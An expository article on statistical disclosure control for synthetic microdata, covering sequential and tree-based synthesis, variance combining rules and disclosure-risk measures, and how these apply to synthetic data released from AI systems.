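# Statistical disclosure control for synthetic microdata, and its use in releasing synthetic data from frontier AI systems

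## Synthetic microdata, disclosure, and the AI releases in question

Microdata are files with one record per person, household or business, as opposed to tables of totals. A census office publishes microdata when it releases a row for every respondent, with that respondent's age, job, region and income, rather than just the number of unemployed people in each county. Researchers want the rows so they can run analyses the office didn't plan, but the office has promised its respondents confidentiality, usually under a statute. Statistical disclosure control (SDC), which US agencies call "disclosure avoidance", is the set of methods for publishing data while limiting what anyone can learn from them about individuals. In one of these methods, the office fits a model to the confidential records and publishes synthetic microdata, which are records drawn from the model, in place of some or all of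 the real ones.

AI developers now face a similar choice because they hold conversations, documents and test questions that they cannot publish unaltered. They or their research partners publish machine-written material instead. Statistical agencies have spent three decades working out how to measure what such substitutes still reveal about the original data. How much of that work applies to AI releases depends first on what counts as a disclosure.

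### Why a file without names still identifies people

Disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation from released data, according to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual by experts from several European statistical offices. Agencies remove names, addresses and identity numbers before they release any microdata. The handbook's chapter *Microdata* explains that this is not enough because the remaining columns include age, sex, occupation, place of residence and family structure, which other people know or can look up in a register. Attributes that an attacker may already know about a target are called key variables, or quasi-identifiers.

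A small invented file shows the problem. A regional health office surveys people who have had treatment for alcohol dependence, and deletes the names.

| Record | Age | Sex | Occupation | District | Relapsed in past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–59 | F | Vet | Northfield | No |
| 2 | 30–34 | M | Teacher | Harbour | Yes |
| 3 | 30–34 | M | Teacher | Harbour | Yes |
| 4 | 40–44 | F | Nurse | Harbour | No |
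| 5 | 40–44 | F | Nurse | Harbour | Yes |

Identity disclosure means linking a released record to a particular person. Northfield has one female vet in her late fifties, so a neighbour who reads the file recognises record 1. European agencies call this the "nosy neighbour" scenario. They also plan for an intruder who holds a public register of named people and matches it to the file on the columns they share. In both cases the danger comes from being rare in the population rather than in the file. If four women in Northfield fitted the description, the neighbour's guess would be right one time in four.

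Attribute disclosure means learning something new about a particular person from the release, with or without finding that person's record. Suppose a colleague knows that a certain Harbour teacher in his early thirties took part. The colleague cannot tell whether the teacher is record 2 or record 3, but still learns that he relapsed, because both men did. The two nurses are better protected because their answers differ.

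Membership inference means deciding whether a particular person's record was in the data used to produce a synthetic file. Suppose the health office withholds the five records and publishes generated ones. Its synthesiser, the model that generates them, is a crude one that draws combinations of values in proportion to how often they occur in the survey. A synthetic vet in her late fifties from Northfield can then appear only if a real one answered the questionnaire. Without using the last column, the neighbour concludes that the vet took part and therefore had treatment for alcohol dependence. Reiter gives the same kind of example in *Synthetic Data*, using four yes/no variables. Only one respondent has the value zero on all four, so a synthetic record of four zeros proves that somebody in the confidential data had those values.

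The harm in revealing that someone is in a dataset depends on who the dataset covers. Reiter doubts that anyone is harmed when others learn that they answered the American Community Survey, a general survey by the US Census Bureau. Harm is more likely with a survey of people with one particular illness, or with the invented survey above.

Researchers disagree about whether a release can disclose information about people who are not in the file. If nearly every male teacher from Harbour in a larger version of the survey had relapsed, a reader could infer that another who had treatment but was not surveyed had probably relapsed too. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, treat this as a form of disclosure. They follow the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 definition, under which a release discloses a value if it lets someone determine that value more accurately than they could without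 it. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) restricts attribute disclosure to people whose records are in the data, and recommends comparing an attacker's success on them with the same attacker's success on people outside the data. On that view, accurate guesses about outsiders raise an ethical question that a privacy metric cannot settle.

The narrower definition is easier to act on. An agency can drop or alter a risky record, but it cannot remove every correlation between job and illness without making the data worthless, as Templ and colleagues accept. But under the narrower definition, a file can pass the test and still help an employer guess which applicants drink.

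### The 1993 proposals

Before synthetic data, agencies protected microdata mainly by merging categories, suppressing values, swapping entries between records or adding random noise. In 1993, in a comment on another article in the *Journal of Official Statistics*, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed publishing synthetic data instead. He had earlier developed multiple imputation for surveys with unanswered questions, in which the analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values drawn from a model. Rubin proposed treating the answers of everyone the survey had not sampled as missing data too (Drechsler and Haensch 2024, *30 Years of Synthetic Data*). The agency would draw a new sample of people from the population list, fill in their answers using models fitted to the real ones, and publish several versions of the result. Having several versions lets users see how much uncertainty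 the modelling adds.

Roderick Little proposed a variant in the same issue of the journal. In it, the agency keeps the records of the people it surveyed and replaces only some of the values, such as the incomes of the very rich or the key variables of respondents who have rare combinations of them.

These proposals introduced the distinction between fully and partially synthetic data, which still organises the field. In fully synthetic data, the synthesiser generates every value of every record. Partially synthetic data keep the real records and replace selected values. In the invented survey, partial synthesis might replace only the age and occupation in record 1. The row would still belong to the vet and hold her true answer about relapse. Full synthesis would produce new rows that don't correspond to any respondent.

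Full synthesis gives stronger protection, but any relationship that the model misses will also be missing from the published file. Partial synthesis depends less on the model but publishes more of the real values. By 1997, the US Federal Reserve Board was replacing monetary values that posed a disclosure risk in one of its surveys, although the theory for drawing valid conclusions from either kind of file took about ten years to work out.

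Synthetic data can still harm real people, because generative models can memorise details of their training data and reproduce them, so a synthetic record may be a near copy of a real one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Google researchers, calls the belief that synthetic data is harmless "a common and dangerous misconception". Reiter agrees that full synthesis largely stops an intruder who tries to match records against a register of named people, since it makes no sense to match an invented row to a real person, but he reports that agencies have no standard way to check what risk remains. For example, the Census Bureau checked its synthetic file of businesses one variable at a time and assumed an attacker with no outside knowledge.

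Agencies can add two further protections, differential privacy (DP) and controlled access. DP mathematically limits how much one unit's data, such as one person's record, can change the probability of any output. Under controlled access, only approved people can use the data, in a monitored setting, and results leave that setting only after staff have checked them.

### Four kinds of AI release

**Synthetic text derived from private records** is the type of AI release most similar to a synthetic survey file. Someone who holds real notes, emails or transcripts uses them to prompt or train a language model, then publishes the model's output. *LusoClin* (2026), a set of synthetic clinical notes in European Portuguese, started from real notes that professionals had already de-identified. Such a release most obviously exposes patients, but a clinical note can also describe a spouse, an employer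 or a doctor who has no separate record in the data.

*LusoClin* concludes that its dataset poses no privacy risk, partly because the synthetic notes passed a threshold for distance from the real ones. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* advises against using stand-alone similarity scores to report privacy. If that advice is right, the conclusion depends mostly on the earlier de-identification, and the details that remain may be enough to identify someone, as with the vet's record.

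Model-written summaries of user conversations are more like a table of totals than like microdata. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In Anthropic's description, Claude first extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. The system then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group that are meant to leave out private information. Finally, the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that three outside research groups had each used the system, now named Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations, and it published the aggregate data from all three projects.

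Those exposed here are the users, anyone they wrote about, and perhaps a firm whose plans an employee pasted into the chat. A summary of a very large group of conversations about tax returns endangers nobody, but a summary of a small, unusual group might let a colleague recognise someone in it. Whether it does depends in part on how well the model identified what was private. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* presents an alternative that uses DP to cap any single user's influence on the result.

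**Model outputs offered as training data** may involve no confidential file. *Privasis* (2026) is a collection of 1.4 million records, including medical visits, legal filings, bank statements and text messages, which a pipeline of AI models wrote without any real document as a source. The researchers released all of it openly. Ponomareva and colleagues class prompting a generic model as a method that does not "directly" use real data. The qualifier matters because the model itself learned from real text and may have memorised some of it. The people at risk are therefore those who wrote or appeared in that text, and because nobody can list them, it is hard even to begin the kind of check an agency would run.

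Releasing synthetic data also exposes the model that generated it, because other models trained on the data acquire some of that model's abilities and possibly its faults. *Privasis* reports that small models trained on its synthetic records outperformed GPT-5 at removing or blurring sensitive details in documents. This is good for privacy, but it also shows how much skill synthetic text can transfer, and a developer might not want to give away every skill this way.

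**Evaluation items, or variants of them,** are the questions and tasks developers use to test their models. Some draw on real users' conversations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an evaluation of which tasks the model prefers. According to *Clio*, an entry in an online guide to the system card, groups of real conversations informed 3,170 of the evaluation's 3,600 tasks. If a developer published such tasks, they might reveal a user's unusual request.

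For most test sets, though, the risk is to the validity of the test. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can happen without an attacker. A developer who collects text from the web also collects the published questions, and the next model's score then partly measures recall of them. Publishing reworded variants instead of the originals resembles partial synthesis, except that the secret is an answer key and there may be no respondent to protect.

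### The question

Hundepool and colleagues describe a release decision as balancing disclosure risk against usefulness. The agency sets the highest risk it will tolerate, then looks for the most useful file that stays under that limit. This works only if the agency has a meaningful measure of risk, and the usual measures come from files with one row per person, a short list of key variables and a few columns to protect.

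Even synthetic tables fit those assumptions poorly. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) notes that the established measures were designed for masked or perturbed data, not for generative models. One of these measures, k-anonymity, requires every combination of key variables to occur at least k times in the file. Drechsler and Haensch point out that a fully synthetic file can break this rule without endangering anyone, because a unique synthetic row may correspond to no real person. But a unique row can also reveal information about a real person, as in the vet's case, and the count alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

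Text is harder still to protect because any detail in a conversation can act as a key variable, so no one can list them all in advance. One user may also have hundreds of conversations, and protecting each separately does not protect the user. The statistical literature gives little direct guidance, since Drechsler and Haensch exclude text and images from their review and Reiter leaves out synthetic data for machine learning. A developer with structured data is in a better position. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs*, for example, describes a synthetic dataset that Google openly released, based on browser users' data. Google could fit a model to differentially private statistics, much as an agency might.

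Open release places no control on who uses the data, how, or for how long, which makes an error in the estimated disclosure risk more harmful. Agencies give researchers more detailed files under licence, and let approved users see more identifiable records in supervised laboratories. *Microdata* explains that with a public file, the file's design and the SDC methods have to manage the whole risk. Anyone can copy an open dataset, combine it with sources that did not exist when its makers tested it, and train a model on it, and the publisher cannot take it back.

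It is unclear whether risk evaluations designed for survey files are still meaningful for these four kinds of release, especially once the data are open to everyone. The answer need not be the same for all four. A test that imitates an attacker might work fairly well on clinical notes but have nothing to measure in a set of exam questions.

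## How agencies build fully and partially synthetic files

What a synthetic file reveals depends on how closely its synthesiser follows the confidential records. Agencies usually build the synthesiser one column at a time, because a single model for a hundred columns of mixed amounts and categories is very hard to write down. The approach rests on a standard identity in probability, which splits the joint distribution of all the columns into a product. For a file that holds age, occupation and relapse, it reads:

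f(age, occupation, relapse) = f(age) × f(occupation | age) × f(relapse | age, occupation)

The term f(occupation | age) is the distribution of occupations among records with a given age. Each further column would add a term that depends on all the columns before it. Each term gives the distribution of a single column, so the agency can model it separately, with whatever method suits that column.

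### Sequential synthesis, step by step

The invented survey of people treated for alcohol dependence might have 500 respondents and three columns: age, occupation and relapse. The health office first draws 500 ages from the distribution of ages in the survey. It then uses the real records to fit a model that predicts occupation from age, and draws an occupation for each synthetic age. Last, it uses the real records again to fit a model that predicts relapse from age and occupation, and draws a relapse value for each synthetic pair of age and occupation. Because these predictions start from synthetic values, no finished row belongs to a particular respondent.

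The office has several choices to make, which Williams, Seeman and Morrison (2026) set out in *tidysynthesis* for users of their software package. The order of the columns matters because later columns can use more of the others as predictors. The office also needs starting data. If it keeps the real values of the first few columns and generates only the rest, it publishes those real values. For each later column, it picks a model and a way of drawing values from it. It may also impose constraints, for instance by redrawing any negative value in a column that cannot go below zero.

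Early synthesisers used regressions, such as a logistic regression for a yes/no column and a linear regression for an amount. A regression reproduces only the relationships the statistician writes into it, so a relapse model that leaves out occupation will weaken any link between relapse and occupation in the synthetic file. The usual advice is therefore to include as many predictors as possible. Drechsler and Haensch point out that this often fails with dozens of categorical columns, because the regression has no stable solution when some predictors nearly duplicate others or predict the outcome perfectly.

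### Trees, and how they copy real records

Classification and regression trees (CART) avoid that difficulty. A tree splits the real records in two on one predictor, such as whether age is under 40, then keeps splitting each part until the records in each final group, or leaf, have similar values in the column to be synthesised. To draw a value for a synthetic record, the agency follows the splits to the matching leaf and picks from the real values there. The agency doesn't have to specify the relationships in advance. Reiter (2003) proposed the method in *Using CART to Generate Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata*, and trees now generate the synthetic extracts of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census data to health and death records.

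The same flexibility means that a tree can reproduce respondents' real answers. If its size isn't limited, it can end up with only one respondent in each leaf. In the invented survey, a leaf that held only the Northfield vet would give her true answer to every synthetic vet of her age. When an agency uses trees that large to replace values in real records, every draw returns the original value, so the output is identical to the confidential file.

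Reiter therefore prunes the trees. For amounts, the values in each leaf must vary by more than a set threshold, and for categories, no single value may exceed a set share of the leaf. He also sets a minimum leaf size, ten records in his simulations, for added protection. Drawing values directly from a leaf would still publish some respondent's exact income, so for amounts he fits a smooth curve to the values in the leaf and draws from the curve.

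He tested this on public records of about 51,000 US household heads, drawing 1,000 samples of 10,000 and replacing large incomes and all benefit, child support and alimony payments with synthetic values. Most results stayed close to the truth, including a regression of income on education, race, sex and marital status, but average income did not. Because the trees slightly overstated high incomes, the 95% confidence intervals from the synthetic files contained the true average only 67.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the real samples.

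Pruning the trees further can make estimates much less accurate while adding little protection. In a second simulation, Reiter replaced age, sex, race and marital status, and imagined an intruder who guesses the original values from the synthetic ones. With light pruning, the intruder guessed all four values correctly for 2.6% of the altered records. A rule that no value could fill more than 90% of a leaf lowered this to 2.2%, but nine of the synthetic confidence intervals then contained the true value less than half the time. Reiter concluded that the added protection was not worth the loss of accuracy.

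The choice of predictors can also lead to copying. Statisticians who fill in missing survey answers often predict each column from all the others, including those later in the order. Drechsler and Haensch describe a case in which trees used this way reproduced most of the original records, because in a file with many categorical columns, the other columns together can determine a value exactly. An agency can prevent this by predicting each column only from earlier ones. Still, in two comparisons they review, sequential trees produced both the most useful and the riskiest synthetic data. Some of the neural networks, which generate all the columns at once, produced data too poor to use, though the comparisons covered few datasets and involved little tuning.

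### Replacing only the risky values

In partial synthesis the agency must also choose which values to replace. By 1997 the US Federal Reserve Board was already replacing risky amounts in the Survey of Consumer Finances. The survey covers household wealth, where a very large holding might identify one family, and the Board publishes the generated amounts alongside the real values it kept. For people in "group quarters", such as prisons and shelters, in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau instead finds the records at high risk and replaces their key variables, according to Reiter. If a county prison has only one inmate in his eighties, for example, replacing his age with a generated one makes him harder to find, while his other answers can stay as he gave them.

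An agency that replaces only selected values should fit its model only to the selected records. If it replaces every income above $100,000 using a model fitted to everybody, some replacements will fall below $100,000 and the published average will be too low. Reiter (2003) tested the effect by simulation in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*. He drew samples of 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and replaced those above 10. When the replacements were based only on the numbers above 10, 94.5% of the 95% intervals contained the true mean, the same share as with the real data. When they were based on the whole sample, 20.7% did. However, if the selected records are few and very similar, the model has little data to fit and the replacements can't differ much from the originals.

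### Replacing almost everything

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) follows US households over several years. The Census Bureau created a synthetic version, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, because it wanted to add tax and Social Security records to the survey answers, which contain misreported earnings, but laws and agreements between agencies prevented it from publishing those records. According to the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), the Bureau first linked the two sources in an internal "Gold Standard File". It then modelled the columns in sequence and released draws from the model. The synthetic file has about 140 variables, fewer than 100 of them from the survey's roughly 2,900, and includes earnings histories going back to the 1950s.

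The National Academies describe every variable in this file as synthetic, whereas Reiter counts around 600 synthesised variables and a handful left at their real values. They may be describing different versions. The file shows what a large synthesis tends to lose. Median earnings and the links between earnings and demographic traits were close to those in the Gold Standard File, but the year-to-year instability of individual earnings was quite different on many measures. A standard analysis also gave different results once researchers merged in state minimum wages, which the synthesis model had not included. The Bureau kept the details of the model confidential, so users could not tell in advance which relationships to trust. It did offer to run their programs on the real file.

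The Bureau had even less freedom with the Longitudinal Business Database, which records the payroll and employment of every US business establishment with paid employees. *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata* (2011), which presents the synthetic version, explains that statistical agencies in most countries release no records on individual establishments because the risk to confidentiality is too great. The American data come from tax files, so both tax law and census law apply. The Bureau may not publish any real value for an establishment, and even the fact that an establishment filed taxes is confidential.

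Reiter shows why each of the older methods fails under these rules. Top-coding, which replaces values above a ceiling with the ceiling, would leave most values exactly as reported. The Bureau would have to swap entries between establishments so often that the swapped columns would no longer relate to the rest of the data. Random noise large enough to disguise the biggest employer in an industry would spoil the data, because payroll and employment are so skewed. For the same reason, the Bureau could not copy the Federal Reserve and replace only the risky amounts. Synthesis was the only form of public file that the Bureau and the tax authority would accept.

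The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* page describes an experimental product of 21 million establishment records for 1976 to 2000. Its developers used the sequential method, with separate models for each industry. According to the page, the product was made "without using original content", but Drechsler and Haensch call it partially synthetic. The disagreement is partly about what "full synthesis" means, and an analyst needs to know which meaning applies before calculating a margin of error.

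### Margins of error from several files

In Rubin's design, the agency releases several files (m of them) to show how much uncertainty the synthesis adds. An analyst who wants to estimate average income, for example, calculates the average and its usual sampling variance in each file, then reports the mean of the m averages. The analyst calculates the variance of that mean (T) from the variance of the m averages around their mean (b) and the average of the m sampling variances (v).

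For partial synthesis, T = v + b/m. The files contain records for the people the agency surveyed, so v already measures the uncertainty from surveying a sample. The term b/m accounts for the extra noise from having only m draws of the replaced values.

For full synthesis, T = (1 + 1/m)b − v. Rubin's procedure draws a new sample of the population for each file. The averages then differ between files because the new samples differ and because the original survey does not determine the model exactly. Subtracting v removes the effect of the new samples, and adding b/m again accounts for the limited number of files.

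With five files (m = 5) and v = 4, the rules give:

| | b = 6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial synthesis | 4 + 6/5 = 5.2 | 4 + 1/5 = 4.2 |
| Full synthesis | 1.2 × 6 − 4 = 3.2 | 1.2 × 1 − 4 = −2.8 |

A variance cannot be negative, so the last result is useless. In theory b should exceed v in fully synthetic files, but an estimate of b from five numbers can easily fall below v by chance. With v = 4 and five files, any b below 3.33 gives a negative answer. The 3.2 also does not mean that full synthesis is more precise here, because the formulas Drechsler and Haensch give for the accompanying t-distribution produce a 95% interval that extends more than twelve standard errors either side of the estimate under full synthesis, compared with about two under partial synthesis.

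Producing more files makes b more stable. Recommendations for full synthesis range from 10 files to 40, and some demonstrations use 100. Partial synthesis usually uses five. But disclosure risk rises with the number of files, because an intruder can average across them. If T is still negative, the analyst can substitute v multiplied by the ratio of synthetic to original records. This substitute is safe but tends to be too large. In the example, where the files are of equal size, it gives 4.

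Using the wrong rule is a worse mistake than having too few files. When Reiter applied the full-synthesis rule to partially synthetic data, the variance estimate was negative in all 5,000 runs. Analysts could easily make this mistake, because most files described as fully synthetic do not follow Rubin's procedure. For these files, the agency fits models to the survey and generates every value, but never draws a new sample from the population list. Drechsler and Haensch treat such a file as partial synthesis with every value replaced, and the partial-synthesis rule applies.

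For full synthesis, the agency must first draw the model's parameters, such as the regression coefficients, from the range that the data make plausible, and then generate records from them. Reiter and Kinney showed in *Inferentially valid partially synthetic data* (2012) that partial synthesis can skip the first step and use the best estimates of the parameters.

Many agencies release only one file, as with the synthetic business database, to limit risk or computing costs. The analyst can't calculate b from one file. If the agency generated every value without drawing a new population sample, the analyst can instead use T = (synthetic records/original records + 1/m)v, which doesn't need b. For a single file of the original size, T is 2v, or 8 in the example. A second file would cut it to 6, and adding more files could never bring it below 4. *PSInference* (Moura, Norouzirad and colleagues,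 2025) offers software for single-file tests that are exact even in small samples. The tests assume that all the columns together follow a multivariate normal distribution, which real survey data seldom do.

All these rules also assume that the synthesis model is right. They measure how much an estimate would vary but not whether it is biased, which is why Reiter's intervals for average income so often missed the true value. The rules matter less in practice than in theory, because most agencies that offer synthetic data for research also offer to rerun the final analysis on the real records.

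### Synthesis from tables already cleared for release

The synthesisers described so far learn from confidential rows, and the agency checks for leaks afterwards. Raab (2026), in *It does what it says on the tin*, proposes checking first, so that the synthesiser uses only tables of counts, called margins, that have passed the agency's disclosure rules.

Raab demonstrates the method on 1901 Scottish census records for 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh, with 11 variables. The agency first applies ordinary disclosure control to the records, merging small categories and grouping ages into bands. It then chooses which relationships to keep. Raab kept all 55 two-way tables, such as age by marital status. With a disclosure limit of 10, the usual rule hides any count below 10, and 29 of the tables had at least one such count.

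Hiding small counts is not enough when many tables are public, since a reader can often recover a hidden count by subtracting the others from a known total. Raab therefore coarsens every count to a multiple of ten: 0 to 9 becomes 10, 10 to 19 becomes 20, and so on. This inflates the totals, so she subtracts 5 from each cell. The row for employers, in a table of employment status by economic activity, changes like this:

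| | Other | Own means | Retired | Unemployed | Working | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 10 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 3,398 | 3 |
| Coarsened | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 3,400 | 10 |
| Minus 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3,395 | 5 |

An algorithm called iterative proportional fitting then builds one large table of every combination of the 11 variables. It rescales the cells to match one margin, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the table closely fits all the margins. Synthetic people are random draws from that table.

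The method guarantees that the synthesiser uses only information that already meets the agency's standard for publication. In the table above, the cell for the one employer living on "own means" and the empty cell for unemployed employers end up with the same count. A synthetic record with either combination is therefore not proof that such a person existed, whereas the synthetic vet produced by the crude synthesiser was. Users also know which relationships the file should preserve, which users of the SIPP file could not find out.

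In the Edinburgh test, the synthetic data matched the real one-way and two-way tables well, and a model of which households kept servants led to the same conclusions with either dataset. The model's confidence intervals from the real and synthetic data overlapped by 68% on average. The weakest results were for three-way tables, mostly those involving sex and age, because the synthesiser used only pairs of variables. An agency can add three-way margins if it knows users will need them.

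The method loses much detail. Exact ages became eight bands, and the number of servants became "any" or "none". Raab dropped ten households in categories too small to keep, including three headed by fishers. Real but rare combinations become hard to distinguish from ones that never occurred, and the agency has to mark the impossible ones by hand. The large table also grows with every variable. Eleven variables produced just over 50 million cells, about as many as Raab's laptop could hold. The SIPP file has around 140 variables.

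Clearance under an agency's rules also does not provide the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy gives. Raab tried dividing a privacy budget equally among the 55 tables, but even with a budget of 10, the added noise left the synthetic data with very little use. She recommends still measuring the disclosure risk of the finished file, and does not settle whether an algorithm could recover the real counts from the coarsened tables. Each coarsened count could represent any of ten real counts, but the known sample size and the overlaps between tables rule out many combinations of real counts.

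## Risk measures computed on the released file

Before releasing a synthetic file, an agency can simulate an attack on it. The agency assumes that an intruder knows a few facts about each respondent, works out what the intruder would conclude from the file, and checks those conclusions against the confidential records. In a partially synthetic file, each row still belongs to a real person, so the intruder starts by looking for the target's row. The rows of a fully synthetic file don't correspond to real people, so the intruder can only use the generated records to guess something about the target.

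### Finding a person's row

*Estimating Risks of Identification Disclosure in Partially Synthetic Data* (Reiter and Mitra, 2009) shows how to calculate the chance that an intruder picks the target's row. The agency chooses which attributes to assume the intruder knows, then counts the rows in each released file that match the target on all of them. An intruder who picks one of the matches at random has a chance of one over the number of matches if the target's row is among them, and zero otherwise. The identification probability is the average of these chances over all the released files.

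Suppose the health office keeps the Northfield vet's row from the invented survey, replaces her age and occupation with generated values, and publishes five versions of the file. A neighbour looks for a female vet aged 55–59 in Northfield:

| File | Matching rows | Vet's own row among them? | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 | No | 0 |
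| 5 | 1 | No | 0 |

The chances add up to 1.75, and dividing by five gives 0.35. If a file contained no match, the agency would assume that the neighbour uses only the attributes the agency left unaltered. With 20 women from Northfield in the survey, such a file would add 1/20 to the total.

The calculation assumes that the neighbour knows the vet took part. Reiter and Mitra consider this prudent, because neighbours may have seen an interviewer at the door. If the neighbour doesn't know this, the chance is usually much smaller, at one over the number of matching people in the whole population.

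The neighbour cannot tell which row is the vet's, so the best strategy is to calculate the same average for every row and choose the highest. The agency repeats this for every respondent and summarises the results in two ways. The expected match risk is the number of people an intruder would find on average. It is a sum over all targets, in which a target adds 1/c if its own row is one of c rows tied for the highest probability. The true match rate is the share of targets whose own row alone has the highest probability. In the example, if no other row reaches 0.35, the vet adds 1 to the expected match risk and counts as a true match.

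Agencies often also report a false match rate, which is the share of targets with a single top row whose top row belongs to someone else. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same methods. *Two-Phase Data Synthesis for Income* (2020) compares two ways of generating incomes for a US health survey. The two-phase method had a slightly higher expected match risk, but the true and false match rates were the same for both. An exact match is unlikely for amounts such as income, even when the generated value is close, so *Identification Risks Evaluation of Partially Synthetic Data with the IdentificationRiskCalculation R Package* (Hornby and Hu, 2021) counts any value within a chosen radius as a match.

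Reiter and Mitra tested their method on the 1987 Survey of Youth in Custody, using records of 2,562 young people in 46 institutions. They replaced every value of institution and race, left ethnicity unaltered, and assumed an intruder who knew all three. They also varied how much the agency published about its synthesis models:

| Published about the models | Files | Targets with a top probability above 0.2 | Expected match risk | True matches |
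|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 143 | 17.8 | 3 |
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | 24.1 | 24 |
| The form of the models | 10 | 4 | 31.4 | 31 |
| The form and the fitted parameters | Any number | 10 | 48.2 | 48 |

An intruder who guessed at random among people of the right ethnicity would correctly identify two people on average, one in each of the two ethnic categories. Even the worst case, 48 people, is under 2% of the targets. With two files and no model details, an intruder who trusted every probability above 0.2 would identify the wrong person most of the time.

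Publishing the models exposes more people than publishing extra files does, because an intruder who has the models can simulate the original values repeatedly. Only five of the 48 matched people had a unique combination of the attributes the intruder knew, so rare combinations were a poor predictor of who was at risk.

### Looking someone up in a fully synthetic file

The row-matching calculation no longer applies when the agency generates every value. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023), a review of synthetic data methods, therefore treats identity disclosure as impossible in fully synthetic files and does not measure it. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2026), in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, still measure it, because an intruder who finds a row that looks like the target may believe the rest of the row. They maintain synthpop, a widely used R package for generating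 synthetic data, and have added two measures to it.

The first measure is the percentage of replicated uniques, which are respondents whose combination of key variables occurs exactly once in the confidential file and exactly once in the synthetic one. Raab and colleagues demonstrate it on 5,000 respondents to a Polish quality-of-life survey, with sex, age, region and size of town as the key variables. In the confidential file, 48.38% of respondents had a unique combination. After synthesis with trees, 22.68% of all respondents had a unique combination that also appeared at least once in the synthetic file, and 14.86% were replicated uniques.

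A replicated unique is an imperfect sign of disclosure. In Reiter's example with four yes/no variables, only one respondent has the combination (0,0,0,0), and the agency draws synthetic records in proportion to how often each of the 16 combinations occurs in the confidential data. Any (0,0,0,0) in the synthetic file therefore proves that somebody gave those answers. With 1,000 respondents and 1,000 synthetic records, there is a 63% chance that the combination appears at least once, but only a 37% chance that it appears exactly once and so counts as a replicated unique. There is a 26% chance that it appears more than once, in which case the intruder is just as certain but the measure does not count it. The measure can also count a record that discloses nothing. A synthesiser that gives every combination some chance of appearing, including those no respondent had, could produce a single (0,0,0,0)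 that would be counted even though it proves nothing.

Whether the intruder learns anything about a particular person depends on what the intruder already knows. Someone who knows that a respondent's first three answers were zero can read off the fourth only if no synthetic record has the combination (0,0,0,1). The second synthpop measure makes this kind of check. Its name, DiSCO, stands for "Disclosive in Synthetic Correct Original", and the software calculates it in three steps. For the depression score in the Polish survey, which has 21 possible values, the first synthetic file gave these results:

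| Step | Share of real respondents |
|---|---|
| The respondent's key variables appear in the synthetic file | 64.90% |
| All synthetic records with those key variables have the same score | 34.18% |
| That score is the respondent's true score (DiSCO) | 9.54% |

In the confidential file, an intruder could use the same four key variables to learn the scores of 53.3% of respondents, so synthesis removed most of the risk. An intruder who inferred a score from the synthetic file whenever all matching records agreed would be wrong about 72% of the time, mostly because there was usually only one matching record.

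An older family of measures uses the correct attribution probability (CAP), the share of matching synthetic records that have the target's true value. CAP counts this share even when the matching records disagree, whereas DiSCO requires them to be unanimous. CAP averaged 16.39% over all respondents in the same file. One variant, TCAP, measures only how often the value is correct when the matching records are unanimous. That helps an intruder decide whether to believe the value, but Raab and colleagues found that TCAP barely changes when the agency releases fewer synthetic records. DiSCO falls, as it should, because fewer respondents then have a match.

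### Estimating a hidden value

Some intruders will use more than a lookup. Bayesian measures start with how likely each possible value seems before the release, then update those probabilities using the synthetic file. Hu (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute and Identification Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data*, gives the rule:

p(value | synthetic data, A, S) ∝ p(synthetic data | value, A, S) × p(value | A, S)

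A is what the intruder knows about the confidential records, and S is what the intruder knows about the synthesiser. Researchers usually assume the worst case for A, in which the intruder knows every confidential record except the target's. Few real intruders know nearly that much, but if the risk is acceptable against this intruder, it should be acceptable against one who knows less.

In Reiter's example, the intruder would know 999 of the 1,000 respondents, none of whom has the combination (0,0,0,0). If all 16 combinations seem equally likely for the last respondent, each has a starting probability of 6.25%. One synthetic record with four zeros then raises the probability of that combination to 100%, because the synthesiser could not have produced the record unless a real respondent had those values. If the synthesiser could produce (0,0,0,0) without a real example, the probability would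 rise by much less, a difference that the count of replicated uniques does not show.

Larger files need computational shortcuts. Hu describes an application to 10,000 people in North Carolina from the 2012 American Community Survey, with 14 categorical variables that can combine in 8,709,120 ways. The researchers considered only 35 candidates for each target: the true record and the 34 that differ from it in one variable. They argued that if the true record does not stand out among its closest neighbours, it will stand out even less in the full set. They also reweighted existing draws of the model's parameters to avoid refitting the synthesiser for each candidate.

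RAPID, the 2026 measure by Templ and colleagues, assumes an intruder with ordinary machine-learning tools and no confidential records. The intruder trains a model on the synthetic file to predict the sensitive attribute from the key variables, then applies it to real people whose key variables are known. For a categorical attribute, the agency looks up the probability g that the model gave to each person's true value and compares it with b, the share of all respondents who have that value:

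r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the overall share, and 1 means it was certain and right. RAPID is the proportion of respondents whose score exceeds a threshold, 0.3 by default. If 60% of respondents are healthy and the model gives a healthy person a 70% chance of being healthy, the score is 0.25 and the agency does not flag that person. If the model gives an 85% chance, the score is 0.625 and the agency flags the person. For an amount such as income, the agency flags everyone whose predicted value is within a set margin of the true value, 10% by default.

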